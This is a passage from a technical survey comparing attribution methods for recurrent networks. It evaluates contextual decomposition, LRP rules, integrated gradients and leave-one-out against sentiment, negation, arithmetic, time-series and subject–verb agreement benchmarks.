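A one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measured how well the scores separated positive from negative phrases. It is the largest amount by which the share of positive phrases scoring above a threshold exceeds the share of negative phrases scoring above the same threshold. It is 1 if every positive phrase scores above every negative phrase, and 0 if the positive share never exceeds the negative share.

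The table also includes a test on single words, the correlation between a word's attribution score and its logistic regression coefficient:

| Method | Word correlation, treebank | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
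| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

CD ranks first in two columns and second in the third, behind cell decomposition on Yelp words. No other method is consistently near the top. Gradient times input has the lowest word correlations but the second-best phrase separation. Integrated gradients nearly matches CD on treebank words but does much worse on phrases. Agreement with a linear model on single words is therefore a poor predictor of how well a method separates opposing phrases.

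The separation statistic doesn't measure whether scores have the right sign, since two distributions can be well separated and both lie below zero. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. With cell decomposition, negative phrases tended to score higher than positive ones.

### How the verdict gets into a word's score

Some invented numbers show how each method mixes the context into the score. Suppose that, relative to a zero baseline, an LSTM outputs 2 for "favorite" alone, −1 for "used to be" alone and −2 for the two together. The interaction is then $-2-2-(-1)=-3$. If it grows with the product of the two inputs, the output is

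$$F(x,y) = 2x - y - 3xy,$$

where $x$ stands for "favorite", $y$ stands for "used to be", and both equal 1 in the review.

| Method | "favorite" | "used to be" | Sum (output: −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Cell decomposition | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| CD | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out again includes the whole interaction in each word's score. Gradient times input uses the slope $2-3y$ at the full sentence, where it is also −1. Integrated gradients averages this slope as $y$ rises from 0 to 1, so "favorite" gets half of the interaction. A larger interaction would make its score negative too.

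Cell decomposition attributes the whole interaction between two words to the later one, as in "not interesting", because earlier words act through the hidden state. The hidden state can also carry a running estimate of the review's sentiment. If the LSTM adds part of that estimate to the cell state at each step, cell decomposition attributes that part to the current word.

The scores for CD assume that the interaction comes from the input or forget gate, so neither word's score includes it.

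Murdoch and colleagues took every positive phrase in the treebank test from a negative review and every negative phrase from a positive one, which makes the effect of context especially strong. Whenever the LSTM classifies the review correctly, a useless method that spreads the logit evenly over all the words gives each phrase a score with the wrong sign, for a separation of about 0. Cell decomposition's result looks much like this. Its mechanism explains why late phrases would be scored according to the review's overall classification, but not why early ones would, so the complete reversal remains partly unexplained.

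### Negation

The negation experiment tests interactions rather than the scores of individual parts. Murdoch and colleagues searched the treebank's training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation, using a list of eleven words such as "not", "lacks" and "never". For each phrase, they calculated the interaction between the negation and the words it negated. They used the treebank's labels to classify each case as a positive negation, such as "isn't a bad film", or a negative one, such as "isn't very interesting".

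CD produced clearly distinct interactions for positive and negative negations, while the leave-one-out interactions for the two overlapped around zero. The CD interactions also lay at the outer edges of the distribution of interactions for all phrases of fewer than five words, so negation produced some of the strongest interactions in the network.

Because CD's inside part is a vector, it can also be used to find similar interactions. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors for words and two-word interactions. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", while those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". Murdoch and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

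The experiment supports the claim that the LSTM learned to handle negation, but it is weaker evidence for CD. If an LSTM scores "very interesting" high and "isn't very interesting" low when it reads each phrase alone, subtracting the first score from the second also gives a negative interaction. Murdoch and colleagues didn't include that simple comparison.

### The objection from context

The case for CD depends on four claims: that the LSTM has learned a positive contribution for "favorite", that linear coefficients and phrase labels show what such contributions are, that CD recovers them, and that a faithful score should measure these contributions rather than the word's effect in the sentence.

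There is reasonable evidence that LSTMs learn contributions of this kind. The coefficient for "favorite" belongs to another model, but Jin and colleagues fed single words to their own LSTMs, and the outputs had correlations of 0.680 and 0.791 with the coefficients of a linear model. So LSTMs generally respond to isolated words much as a linear model does.

The case for using coefficients and labels as a standard is weaker. In their 2019 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues call the correlation test inadequate because a bag-of-words model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. They add that comparisons with phrase labels may also mislead, because raters didn't judge the phrases as parts of a particular sentence. If an LSTM treats "favorite" as negative evidence after "used to be", a negative score for the word is faithful to the model even though it disagrees with the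 coefficient.

Jin and colleagues' results bear this out, although they use the correlation as a measure of quality. These are their word correlations for LSTMs:

| Method | Treebank | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.649 | 0.694 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.745 |
| Word fed to the network alone | 0.680 | 0.791 |
| Leave-one-out averaged over contexts from the dataset | 0.727 | 0.909 |

The best result on both datasets comes from averaging a word's effect over many texts. That average contains little information about any one sentence, but it is close to what a linear coefficient represents. The test therefore gives higher scores to methods that remove context, even when the context affected the prediction being explained.

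The table also casts doubt on whether CD recovers the contributions well. Feeding the network the word by itself gives a higher correlation than CD on both datasets. On the treebank, CD's correlation is slightly lower than leave-one-out's, although it was much higher in the original experiment. The networks differed, and the leave-one-out scores may have too, since Murdoch and colleagues describe theirs as changes in log probability, whereas Jin and colleagues use the score before the softmax. A log probability hardly changes when the network is very confident, which could have lowered leave-one-out's correlation in the original experiment.

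A list of top-scoring words is not enough to show that a method separates positive from negative evidence. In a later chapter, Singh and colleagues offer such a list as a "reality check" on their version of CD, with "pleasurable" and "glorious" among the positive words and "grotesque" among the negative ones. But Arras and colleagues got a similar list from LRP in 2017, with "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous" near the top for "very positive". A list compiled from a whole dataset favours words with a consistent sentiment, so methods that treat context very differently can produce similar lists.

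Murdoch writes in his thesis that validation was a recurring challenge and that each new method needed its own evaluation scheme.

### What CD's defenders can reply

The remaining claim, that a faithful score should leave out the context, depends on the purpose of the explanation. Explaining how an LSTM turns the "good" in "not good" into evidence against a film requires separate scores for "good", "not" and the interaction between them. A score for "good" that already includes part of the interaction hides the step that needs explaining. Singh and colleagues' phrase trees depend on this separation. On this view, labels that ignore the rest of the sentence are an appropriate standard for CD's score, because the score is supposed to ignore it too.

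The reply is stronger if a trained network actually separates a word's own contribution from the effect of its context. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) provide evidence for this without using attribution scores. They studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Its hidden state stored a running estimate of the sentiment as a position along a line. Words such as "awesome" and "awful" moved the state along the line, while words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed it off the line for a few steps, during which the network responded differently to the next words.

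To measure the difference, they used the matrix $J(h)$ of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the word vector $x$, when the current state is $h$. If $h^*$ is a state on the line, $h'$ is the state after a modifier and $w$ holds the output weights, the next word's effect on the logit is approximately

$$w^\top J(h')\,x \;\approx\; w^\top J(h^*)\,x \;+\; \sum_{p=1}^{3} \big[(h'-h^*)^\top m_p\big]\; w^\top A_p\, x .$$

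The vectors $m_p$ and matrices $A_p$ are the same for all modifiers. The first term is the word's effect without a modifier. The sum is an interaction. Each of its terms multiplies the size of the modifier's push by a number that depends on the next word. Three terms captured 98% of the variation in $J$ across modifiers.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the off-line part of the state at every step. This disrupted the effects of context, but the network could still add up the sentiment of individual words. An LSTM trained on the same task handled modifiers in a very similar way. These results let us define "the contribution of 'good' without 'not'" in terms of the network's own computation, which we can't do with a coefficient from another model.

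The separation isn't perfectly clean, however. They chose the off-line directions to be perpendicular to the line, so removing them could not change the position on the line. A word's effect also depended on its place in the review, even without a modifier nearby. The GRU's learned starting state strengthened the first words, much as "extremely" would, and words near the end counted for more because their initial effect hadn't yet faded. A word's contribution can therefore be defined only relative to some reference state. Nobody compared CD's scores with the first term of the formula, so the study supports CD's aim more than its scores.

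*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) offers indirect support for CD's scores. They trained an image network to recognise skin cancer from photographs in which coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions, and added a penalty whenever CD gave the patches a non-zero score. On test images without patches, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Penalising gradients instead of CD scores lowered it to 0.46. If CD's scores were unrelated to what the network used, the penalty should not have helped. But the network was convolutional and had no gates, and its version of CD used different rules, so the result provides little evidence about how CD treats gates in an LSTM.

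### LRP scores for negation and intensifiers

LRP can also give the two words in "not good" opposite signs, although it doesn't try to remove the context. In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues applied the signal-take-all rule to an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They built short phrases from lists of negations, intensifiers and sentiment words, and averaged the scores over many phrases of each type. The target was always the class that the LSTM predicted:

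| Type of phrase | Target class | Average scores | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | very 0.8, bad 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | negative | not 2.74, very −0.34, good −2.00 | 1,745 |

In the first row, the negation is evidence for "negative" and the positive word is evidence against it. An intensifier takes the sign of the word it strengthens, so "very" is evidence for the predicted class in "very good" but against it in "not very good".

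These scores measure something different from CD's, because LRP divides up the logit that the network produced for the whole phrase. Arras and colleagues used only negations that the LSTM classified as neutral when it read them alone, so the 2.5 for "not" probably reflects its effect on a positive word rather than what it would contribute by itself.

The heat maps in Arras and colleagues' 2017 paper show the same dependence in real sentences. With "very negative" as the target class, "n't" counted as evidence for the class when followed by "funny" and against it when followed by "waste". In CD, a reversal like this belongs in the interaction, and the score of "n't" itself should stay roughly the same.

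Methods that explain the word in context can still give it different signs. LRP gives "good" a share of −1.4 towards "negative", which makes the word positive evidence. Leave-one-out can give the opposite sign, as it does for "interesting" in "not interesting". LRP's result may be partly due to the LSTM processing each phrase in both directions. In the backward direction, it processed "good" before the negation, so it could store positive content before the negation had any effect.

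The averages cover only successful cases. In the first row, "not" stands for "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", but not for the word "not" itself. Arras and colleagues chose these five because each made at least 40% of its phrases negative, and they averaged only the phrases that the LSTM classified as negative. With their full list of negations, the LSTM classified 60% of the negated positive phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive.

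Negating a negative word hardly ever reversed the sentiment the LSTM predicted. The network classified 81% of such phrases as negative and 18% as very negative, so there was no pattern of successful negation to average. This is a limitation of the network, and a faithful attribution method should not attribute a reversal of sentiment to these negations.

Scoring words in context is often more useful for diagnosing a mistake. The same LSTM misclassified the very positive sentence "it never fails to engage us". LRP identified "fails" as the cause and showed little effect from "never". Yet the LSTM correctly classified "never engages us" as negative, so it could respond to "never" in other contexts. Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed the negation. A list of what each word contributes alone would not have provided this explanation, which is specific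 to the sentence.

### Errors and answers to a different question

Leave-one-out correctly scores "favorite" as negative in "used to be my favorite", because the word's effect in that context is negative. A negative score from gradient times input is correct for the same reason, as long as the gradient predicts the actual change in output reasonably well.

The defence doesn't apply to cell decomposition's result on the treebank. Leave-one-out includes all of a phrase's interaction with its context, and it still separated positive from negative phrases with a statistic of 0.58. So even in context, positive phrases generally pushed the output up more than negative ones. A method that reverses this order is wrong about both the phrases' effects in the review and their contributions alone.

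Integrated gradients probably made errors too. In the invented example it takes only half of the interaction, so it should separate the phrases better than leave-one-out does, but its statistic was just 0.33. The baseline of full stops may be one cause. If the LSTM gives a row of full stops a positive score, the scores in every review have to sum to a lower total, which would help explain why 87% of the positive phrases came out negative. Another possible cause is the numerical problems that Murdoch and colleagues had with this method.

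Gradient norms and squared gradients have no sign, so it is a mistake to treat them as evidence for a class. In the 2017 heat maps, squared gradients marked "thrilling" and "must-see" as relevant to the class "very negative".

CD's positive score for "favorite" appropriately describes what the word contributes alone. Explaining why the review came out negative also requires the score for "used to be" and the interaction between the two. CD's scores are meant to exclude the surrounding words, so CD is wrong by its own standard when those words change a score. For a single word or phrase, running the LSTM on it alone avoids this problem.

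## Tests where the right answer is known

When a word's attribution score looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the network. If an LSTM has learned something odd about a word, an accurate method should give that word an odd score. Synthetic tasks help separate the two cases. A researcher generates sequences by a known rule, trains networks on them, and keeps only the networks whose outputs match the rule almost perfectly on new sequences. If a method then gives high scores to inputs that the rule ignores, the method is probably at fault. Some doubt always remains, because a network can often reach the right output without using the rule that generated the data.

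### Adding and subtracting two numbers

For their 2019 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues adapted the adding problem, a 1990s task for testing an LSTM's memory. Each step of the sequence has two entries. At two random positions, $a$ and $b$, the first entry holds a number the network should use, $n_a$ or $n_b$, and the second is zero. At every other position, the first entry is zero and the second holds a number the network should ignore. The target output is $n_a + n_b$ in one version of the task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other.

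The original problem used separate markers to point out the two numbers. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it is unclear what score a marker should get. They take the right scores to be $n_a$ for the first number, $n_b$ or $-n_b$ for the second, and zero everywhere else.

The numbers have absolute values between 0.5 and 1. They can be positive or negative in the addition task but are always positive in the subtraction task. Each LSTM has one memory cell and a linear output without a bias, for a total of 17 parameters. It is trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached a good solution. Arras and colleagues kept 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

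They measured the correlation between each number and its score, and the share of the total absolute score that fell on the two positions that count. The averages over 50 networks, in per cent, were:

| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
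| Leave-one-out | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, equal shares | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| CD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

Four methods pass on addition, but only gradient times input and signal-take-all LRP pass on subtraction. Addition doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so the network can sum the first entries. For subtraction, the network has to keep track of whether a number has already appeared, and Arras and colleagues say it uses its gates for this.

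On subtraction, the proportional and absolute rules did no better than spreading the score evenly across the sequence, which would give the two numbers about 15% of it because they occupy two of the 13 or 14 positions. Arras and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference between the output and the sum of the two numbers' scores. Leave-one-out, CD and the three failing LRP rules all had errors of 0.04 to 0.05, close to the error of about 0.042 that would result on subtraction from giving every input a score of zero. Gradient times input and signal-take-all had errors below 0.001.

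CD's results also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 points for the first number and 29 for the second. Arras and colleagues had already changed how the published code marks the end of a phrase, which improved CD's results in all their experiments, so an indexing mistake doesn't explain the variation.

### Reasons for passing and failing

Gradient times input passes this test almost automatically. If a network's output follows $n_a - n_b$ closely as the numbers vary, its gradient must be near 1 for $n_a$ and near −1 for $n_b$. Multiplying by the inputs then gives roughly $n_a$ and $-n_b$. The output hardly changes with the irrelevant numbers, so their gradients are near zero. The method's success therefore follows from the network's accuracy on a linear target and provides no evidence about how the method handles saturated gates.

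Signal-take-all has no such guarantee, so its result is more informative. It indicates that in these small networks the numbers pass through the candidate and the cell state, as the rule assumes.

The other three LRP rules fail even on addition, probably because they lose relevance at every forget gate. The equal-shares rule gives half of the old memory's relevance to the gate at each step, so a number seven steps from the end keeps less than 1% of its relevance through the cell state alone. The rest goes to the gates' inputs, which include the numbers to be ignored. The proportional and absolute rules can lose relevance even faster, because an open gate takes most of it when the stored value is small.

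Arras and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out does poorly because a network trained on two numbers handles a single number badly. The task's inputs support this. Every step in training has exactly one non-zero entry, but blanking a step makes both entries zero. In the subtraction task, the numbers to be ignored are always at least 0.5, so a zero in the second entry indicates that the position counts. Blanking an irrelevant step could make the network treat it as one of the two numbers, which would explain why about three quarters of the absolute leave-one-out score fell on positions that should have scored zero.

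For CD, Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates make its linearization of the sigmoid and tanh units inaccurate. The two parts CD assigns always add up to the unit's exact value, so the inaccuracy would have to be in how CD divides that value between the chosen input and the rest. They present both causes as possibilities and did not test either.

### The answer that the test assumes

CD leaves gate interactions out of single-word scores, and this could also have contributed to its failure. Consider an idealised network that adds the first number it receives and subtracts any later one. With both numbers, its output is $n_a - n_b$. With only the first it is $n_a$, and with only the second it is $+n_b$, because that number is now the first to arrive. The interaction is

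$$(n_a - n_b) - n_a - n_b = -2n_b .$$

The methods would divide it like this:

| Treatment of the interaction | First number's score | Second number's score | Correlations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| second number gets all of it | $n_a$ | $-n_b$ | 100, −100 |
| neither gets it (stand-alone scores) | $n_a$ | $n_b$ | 100, 100 |
| both get all of it (leave-one-out) | $n_a - 2n_b$ | $-n_b$ | 45, −100 |
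| half each (Shapley value) | $n_a - n_b$ | $0$ | 71, undefined |

Only the first row passes. Exact Shapley values would fail, even though they are complete and each is correct by the Shapley definition. Even with the markers removed, the question of how much credit a marker should get remains, because the first number now acts as a marker for the second. The test's right answer gives the first number no credit for this role, just as signal-take-all gives none to a gate. This is reasonable if the question is where the value $-n_b$ came from, but it favours methods that also give gates no credit.

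We can only infer how far this explains CD's actual scores. In the idealised network, CD's correlations would be 100 and 100, but in the trained networks they were −25.9 and −50.0. Interactions with later steps could account for part of the gap. If other steps hold the forget gate open, a number's CD score shrinks with its distance from the end of the sequence, as it does for phrases far from the end of a text. The numbers only range from 0.5 to 1, so differences in distance could easily outweigh differences in value and pull the correlation towards zero. This would not happen on addition if the bias alone held the gate open.

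But missing interactions are probably only part of the cause, because they don't explain why the average correlation for the first number is negative, or why CD gets the sign for the second number right more often than not. Scoring the two numbers as a pair would help to settle this, because the pair's score includes their interaction, but Arras and colleagues scored only single positions. Generalised contextual decomposition would be another useful comparison, because it avoids this loss with distance.

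The trained networks also differ from the leave-one-out row, giving 99.0 and −69.0 where the idealised network gives 45 and −100. The high first figure suggests that the trained networks still subtracted the second number when the first was blanked, as they would if they processed the blank as a number.

### More cells and other limits

The test covers one memory cell and a linear target, and Arras and colleagues present it as a necessary but not sufficient condition. They left out integrated gradients because it had done worse than CD and signal-take-all LRP in earlier comparisons. The result of integrated gradients on this test would be hard to predict, because its path shrinks all the numbers towards zero at once and the training data contained no relevant number smaller than 0.5.

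In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues report a more important limit. Signal-take-all gets worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suggest that the gates may then also store the values of the numbers. The same can happen on addition when all the numbers are positive.

A gate could cause this because an LSTM can write 0.8 into memory in two ways. It can open the input gate fully and set the candidate to 0.8, or it can set the gate to 0.8 and use the bias to hold the candidate at a constant value near 1. In the second case, signal-take-all assigns all the relevance to the candidate, where it ends in the bias, so the number gets none. Gradient times input would still give the right score. The gate's value can't be negative, which may be why the problem appears on addition when the numbers are all positive.

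The chapter gives no figures for the decline. The decline matters because LSTMs for language usually have hundreds of cells, and the near-perfect result in the table may depend on the network being too small to store numbers in its gates. Arras and colleagues propose changing either the LSTM or the product rule, and they change both in the Moneybag experiment.

### Finding the right position

Yang, Tresp and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM to detect whether a random sequence of handwritten digits contained a zero, then checked that the zeros got high relevance. As Arras and colleagues point out, this treats relevance as practically binary. It tests whether a method finds the right position, but is a weak test of whether the score is the right size. Leave-one-out could also miss every zero in a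 sequence that has several, because each one is redundant.

Time-series benchmarks also test whether a method finds the right positions. Ismail and colleagues' 2020 benchmark uses series with 50 features and 50 time steps, generated by seven kinds of background process, such as noise, waves and series that depend on their own past. In most datasets, the two classes differ by a block of raised or lowered values, as in their 2019 test. The block covers more than 35% of the values in some datasets and less than 5% in others, and in some it moves from one series to the next.

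The researchers measured precision, the share of the total attribution score that falls on informative values, and recall, the share of the informative part that a method finds. To test the effect of removing values, they replaced those values with new draws from the background process, so the altered series looked much more like the training data than a series with blanks would.

Across the networks tested, including LSTMs, the scoring methods usually found the right time steps but not the right features within them. If one feature at a step got a high score, nearly all the others at that step did too. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the scoring method did. On most datasets, the methods whose top-ranked values lowered accuracy fastest when removed also had the lowest precision and recall. A method can therefore rank well on a test based on removing inputs but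 near the bottom on a test with known positions.

A faithful method can have low recall, because a network doesn't need every informative value. If the background is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of ten informative values has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A block covering 35% of the series contains 875 such values, so an accurate network could ignore almost all of them. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not use all the informative features. Low precision is harder to excuse, since it means that the method assigns importance to noise.

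They also proposed a remedy called temporal saliency rescaling, which blanks one time step at a time and measures how much all the scores change, then does the same for each feature within the important steps, and multiplies the two results. For plain gradients in a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The method requires many more gradient calculations, up to 2,550 for a series of this size.

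The 2019 test also includes a control for the early block, which the ordinary LSTM had failed to learn. Ismail and colleagues trained other LSTMs that pool the hidden states of all time steps before classifying. These correctly classified 99.9% of the series with an early block, but the overlap between their gradients and the informative values was only 0.002 or 0.007, depending on the kind of pooling. The gradients' distance from the correct map, a second measure, was about 1.01 or 1.02. A map of zeros would have a distance of exactly 1, so the low overlap may mostly reflect how small the gradients were.

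### Newer time-series benchmarks

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ShapeX*, object that many synthetic datasets mark the informative segment with unusually large values. A method can then succeed by highlighting extremes. They instead insert short patterns into series of 800 steps. The class depends on how many patterns there are or on which type they are, and the patterns are either as high as the background wave or higher. For an LSTM, the areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, were:

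| What determines the class | Integrated gradients | Best of four time-series methods | ShapeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of patterns, same height | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.742 |
| number of patterns, higher | 0.514 | 0.501 | 0.817 |
| type of pattern, same height | 0.247 | 0.201 | 0.603 |
| type of pattern, higher | 0.445 | 0.317 | 0.670 |

Integrated gradients did better than all four existing time-series methods on every dataset, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' results for GRUs. But it did much worse when the type of pattern mattered and the pattern's height didn't make it stand out.

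ShapeX, Huang and colleagues' own method, first learns typical patterns from the labelled training data. It then divides each series into segments that match those patterns and estimates a Shapley value for each segment by running the network with other segments flattened. Because the segments come from the data, ShapeX has an advantage that has little to do with the network. On heart recordings in which experts had marked the relevant parts, it scored 0.72 for each of a transformer, a convolutional network and an LSTM, while integrated gradients ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. Huang and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but if the three networks used different parts of the signal, faithful scores should have differed too. Agreement with known positions is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses those positions.

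Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Baer (2026) notes in *xaitimesynth* that each study currently rebuilds its synthetic data from scratch, and offers a package that generates series and records where the informative segment is. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses a similar design to study whether an evaluation favours one class over another, for example when one class has a longer informative segment. It places the segments at random so that a network can't classify a series by position alone.

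The problem remains open for time series in general. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), RISE and LIME, which both score inputs by perturbing them, were the best at isolating the relevant segments, but no method's scores closely matched the correct distribution.

### Randomising the weights

Another check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and computes the scores again, so it doesn't require a known correct score for any input. If the scores hardly change, they can't describe what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018. Arras and colleagues mention it but don't apply it to their LSTMs, and published results for gated recurrent networks are hard to find. Pham and colleagues' randomisation test used classifiers based on BERT. The closest experiment on LSTMs is Singh and colleagues'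 study, in which students compared a trained network with a partly shuffled copy. That test depended on the students' judgement as well as on the scores.

Applying the check to an LSTM would need some care. With small random weights and no biases, every forget gate is close to 0.5, so the cell state keeps only 0.1% of a word's content after ten more steps. Most methods would then give the last words the highest scores. If the trained network also favoured late words, the rankings from the random and trained networks could look similar even for a method that reflects the weights accurately. Comparing words at the same distance from the end would reduce this problem.

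Passing would be weak evidence anyway, because all four LRP rules use the network's weights and their scores should therefore change when the weights do. The proportional rule would probably pass, even though it could not identify the two numbers being added in a sum.

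## Tests on real text

No rule gives the correct score for each word of a real film review, so researchers have used three indirect tests. They delete words and measure the change in the prediction, splice documents together and check which piece the top-scored word comes from, or use grammar to decide which word should matter. Each test relies on an assumption about the network, and the choice of test affects which methods perform best.

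### Deleting words

Arras and colleagues followed their arithmetic tasks with a deletion test on the five-class sentiment LSTM from their negation examples, which classifies only 46.3% of full sentences correctly. In each of the 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words, they scored every word for the sentence's true class and deleted up to three words. If the LSTM had classified the sentence correctly, they deleted the highest-scored words first and measured the fall in accuracy; otherwise, they deleted the lowest-scored words first and measured the rise. The test assumes that a faithful method ranks words by how much their removal changes the prediction.

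They rescaled the results so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words chosen by leave-one-out on probabilities scores 100:

| Method | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out, logit | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
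| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal shares | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations in the first column are as high as 16 points, so signal-take-all LRP, CD and leave-one-out are effectively tied in that column. The squared gradient does worse than random on opposing words because it is never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly matter, such as "the", rather than to words that contradict the true class.

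LRP, CD and gradient times input are all much worse at finding opposing words than supporting ones. Part of this drop comes from explaining only the true class's logit, which misses words that oppose that class by raising another class's logit. Leave-one-out's own score drops from 100 to 50 when it uses the logit instead of the probability. Relative to the logit version, LRP does equally well on both kinds of word, but CD and gradient times input still do worse on opposing words. Explaining the difference between the two logits might close some of the gap, but Arras and colleagues did not try it.

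The test also favors leave-one-out on probabilities, the method that scores 100, because the two measure almost the same thing. For a single word, they differ only in that leave-one-out replaces the word with zeros and records how much the true class's probability falls, while the test deletes the word and records accuracy. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the method as the upper reference for that reason. LRP's 97 therefore means that its top words are about as influential as those found by brute force, which is a good result for a method that doesn't remove any words. LRP's lower score does not mean that leave-one-out is more faithful, and on the subtraction task leave-one-out put most of its score on irrelevant numbers.

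Only the order of the scores matters in this test. In the two-word example, leave-one-out gives the gate word −0.381, while signal-take-all LRP and CD give it zero. All three rank the signal word above the gate word, so they would get the same result, although only leave-one-out's score shows the suppression. In a longer sentence, a gate word with a score of zero would rank among the neutral words, and deleting the lowest-scored words first could miss it. LRP's result suggests that this had little effect on its performance on these sentences.

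Deleting words also produces broken sentences, and Poerner and colleagues object that the network may react to the damaged syntax rather than to the loss of the word's content. Arras and colleagues acknowledge in their chapter on LSTMs that some sentences end up broken. They extended the test to five deleted words and found much the same ranking of methods. They also got similar results when they replaced words with zero vectors instead of deleting them. This makes it less likely that the results are due to deletion alone, but sentences with zeroed words are also unnatural.

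### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues designed a test that leaves every sentence intact. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, joined them in groups of ten, and had the network classify each group. In what they call the pointing game, a method gets a hit if the word it scores highest for the predicted class lies in a sentence from a document of that class. The success rates for Yelp reviews in the section on leave-one-out come from this test.

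The test assumes that the strongest evidence for a class usually comes from documents with that label. A positive review can contain neutral or negative sentences, so even a perfect method would sometimes fail. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into the absolute figures but consider comparisons between methods valid.

With two classes, a random word is a hit about 70% of the time, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. The newsgroup version, which uses posts from 20 discussion groups, separates them better because a random word is a hit only about 20% of the time. The researchers discarded 14% to 20% of these documents because the predicted class matched none of the sentences.

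### Subject and verb

The agreement test uses unmodified sentences from Wikipedia. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. An attribution method scores a hit if it gives the subject the highest score. The test assumes that the network relies on the subject whenever it predicts correctly. It covers about 1.4 million correct predictions, so sampling error is negligible.

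These are the success rates, in per cent, for methods that explain the logit:

| Method | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Agreement, GRU | Agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 45 | 25 | 48 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 81 | 60 | 90 | 78 |
| Leave-one-out, zero vectors | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
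| LRP, signal-take-all | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT, gates as weights | 82 | 78 | 91 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 85 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
| Random word | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | 66 | 66 |

LRP and DeepLIFT are the only methods near the top in all four columns, but their advantage over the gradient methods is mostly on the LSTM. On GRUs, integrated gradients is within a point of LRP on both tests.

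Gradients did poorly on newsgroups with the LSTM, which Poerner and colleagues attributed to large cell values saturating the tanh. Integrating the gradient raised the success rate only from 59% to 60%, although they had expected it to fix the problem. They suggest that the integral may have needed finer steps. They used 50 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues needed for their LSTM translation system. Gradients may have worked better on the GRU because its state always stays between −1 and 1, where tanh and sigmoid units are close to linear.

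The same pattern appears in a small benchmark of about 140 posts for which people had listed the relevant words. On the GRU, gradient times input picked a listed word in 80% of posts and LRP in 85%. On the LSTM, the figures were 14% for gradient times input, 74% for LRP and 21% for integrated gradients. Agreement with these lists mainly measures plausibility, but the lists are not the main reason gradient times input failed on the LSTM, since it did well against them on the GRU.

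LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random snippets of up to six words. It does best on newsgroups, where a few words usually identify the topic, and badly on agreement, where the subject can be far from the verb. A method can therefore do well on hybrid documents without capturing any long-range effect of a gate.

The agreement test has a different bias. Without using the network, choosing the word just before the verb finds the subject 66% of the time. A method that favours late words will therefore do reasonably well, and vanishing gradients will lower a method's score less than in a test where the evidence comes early.

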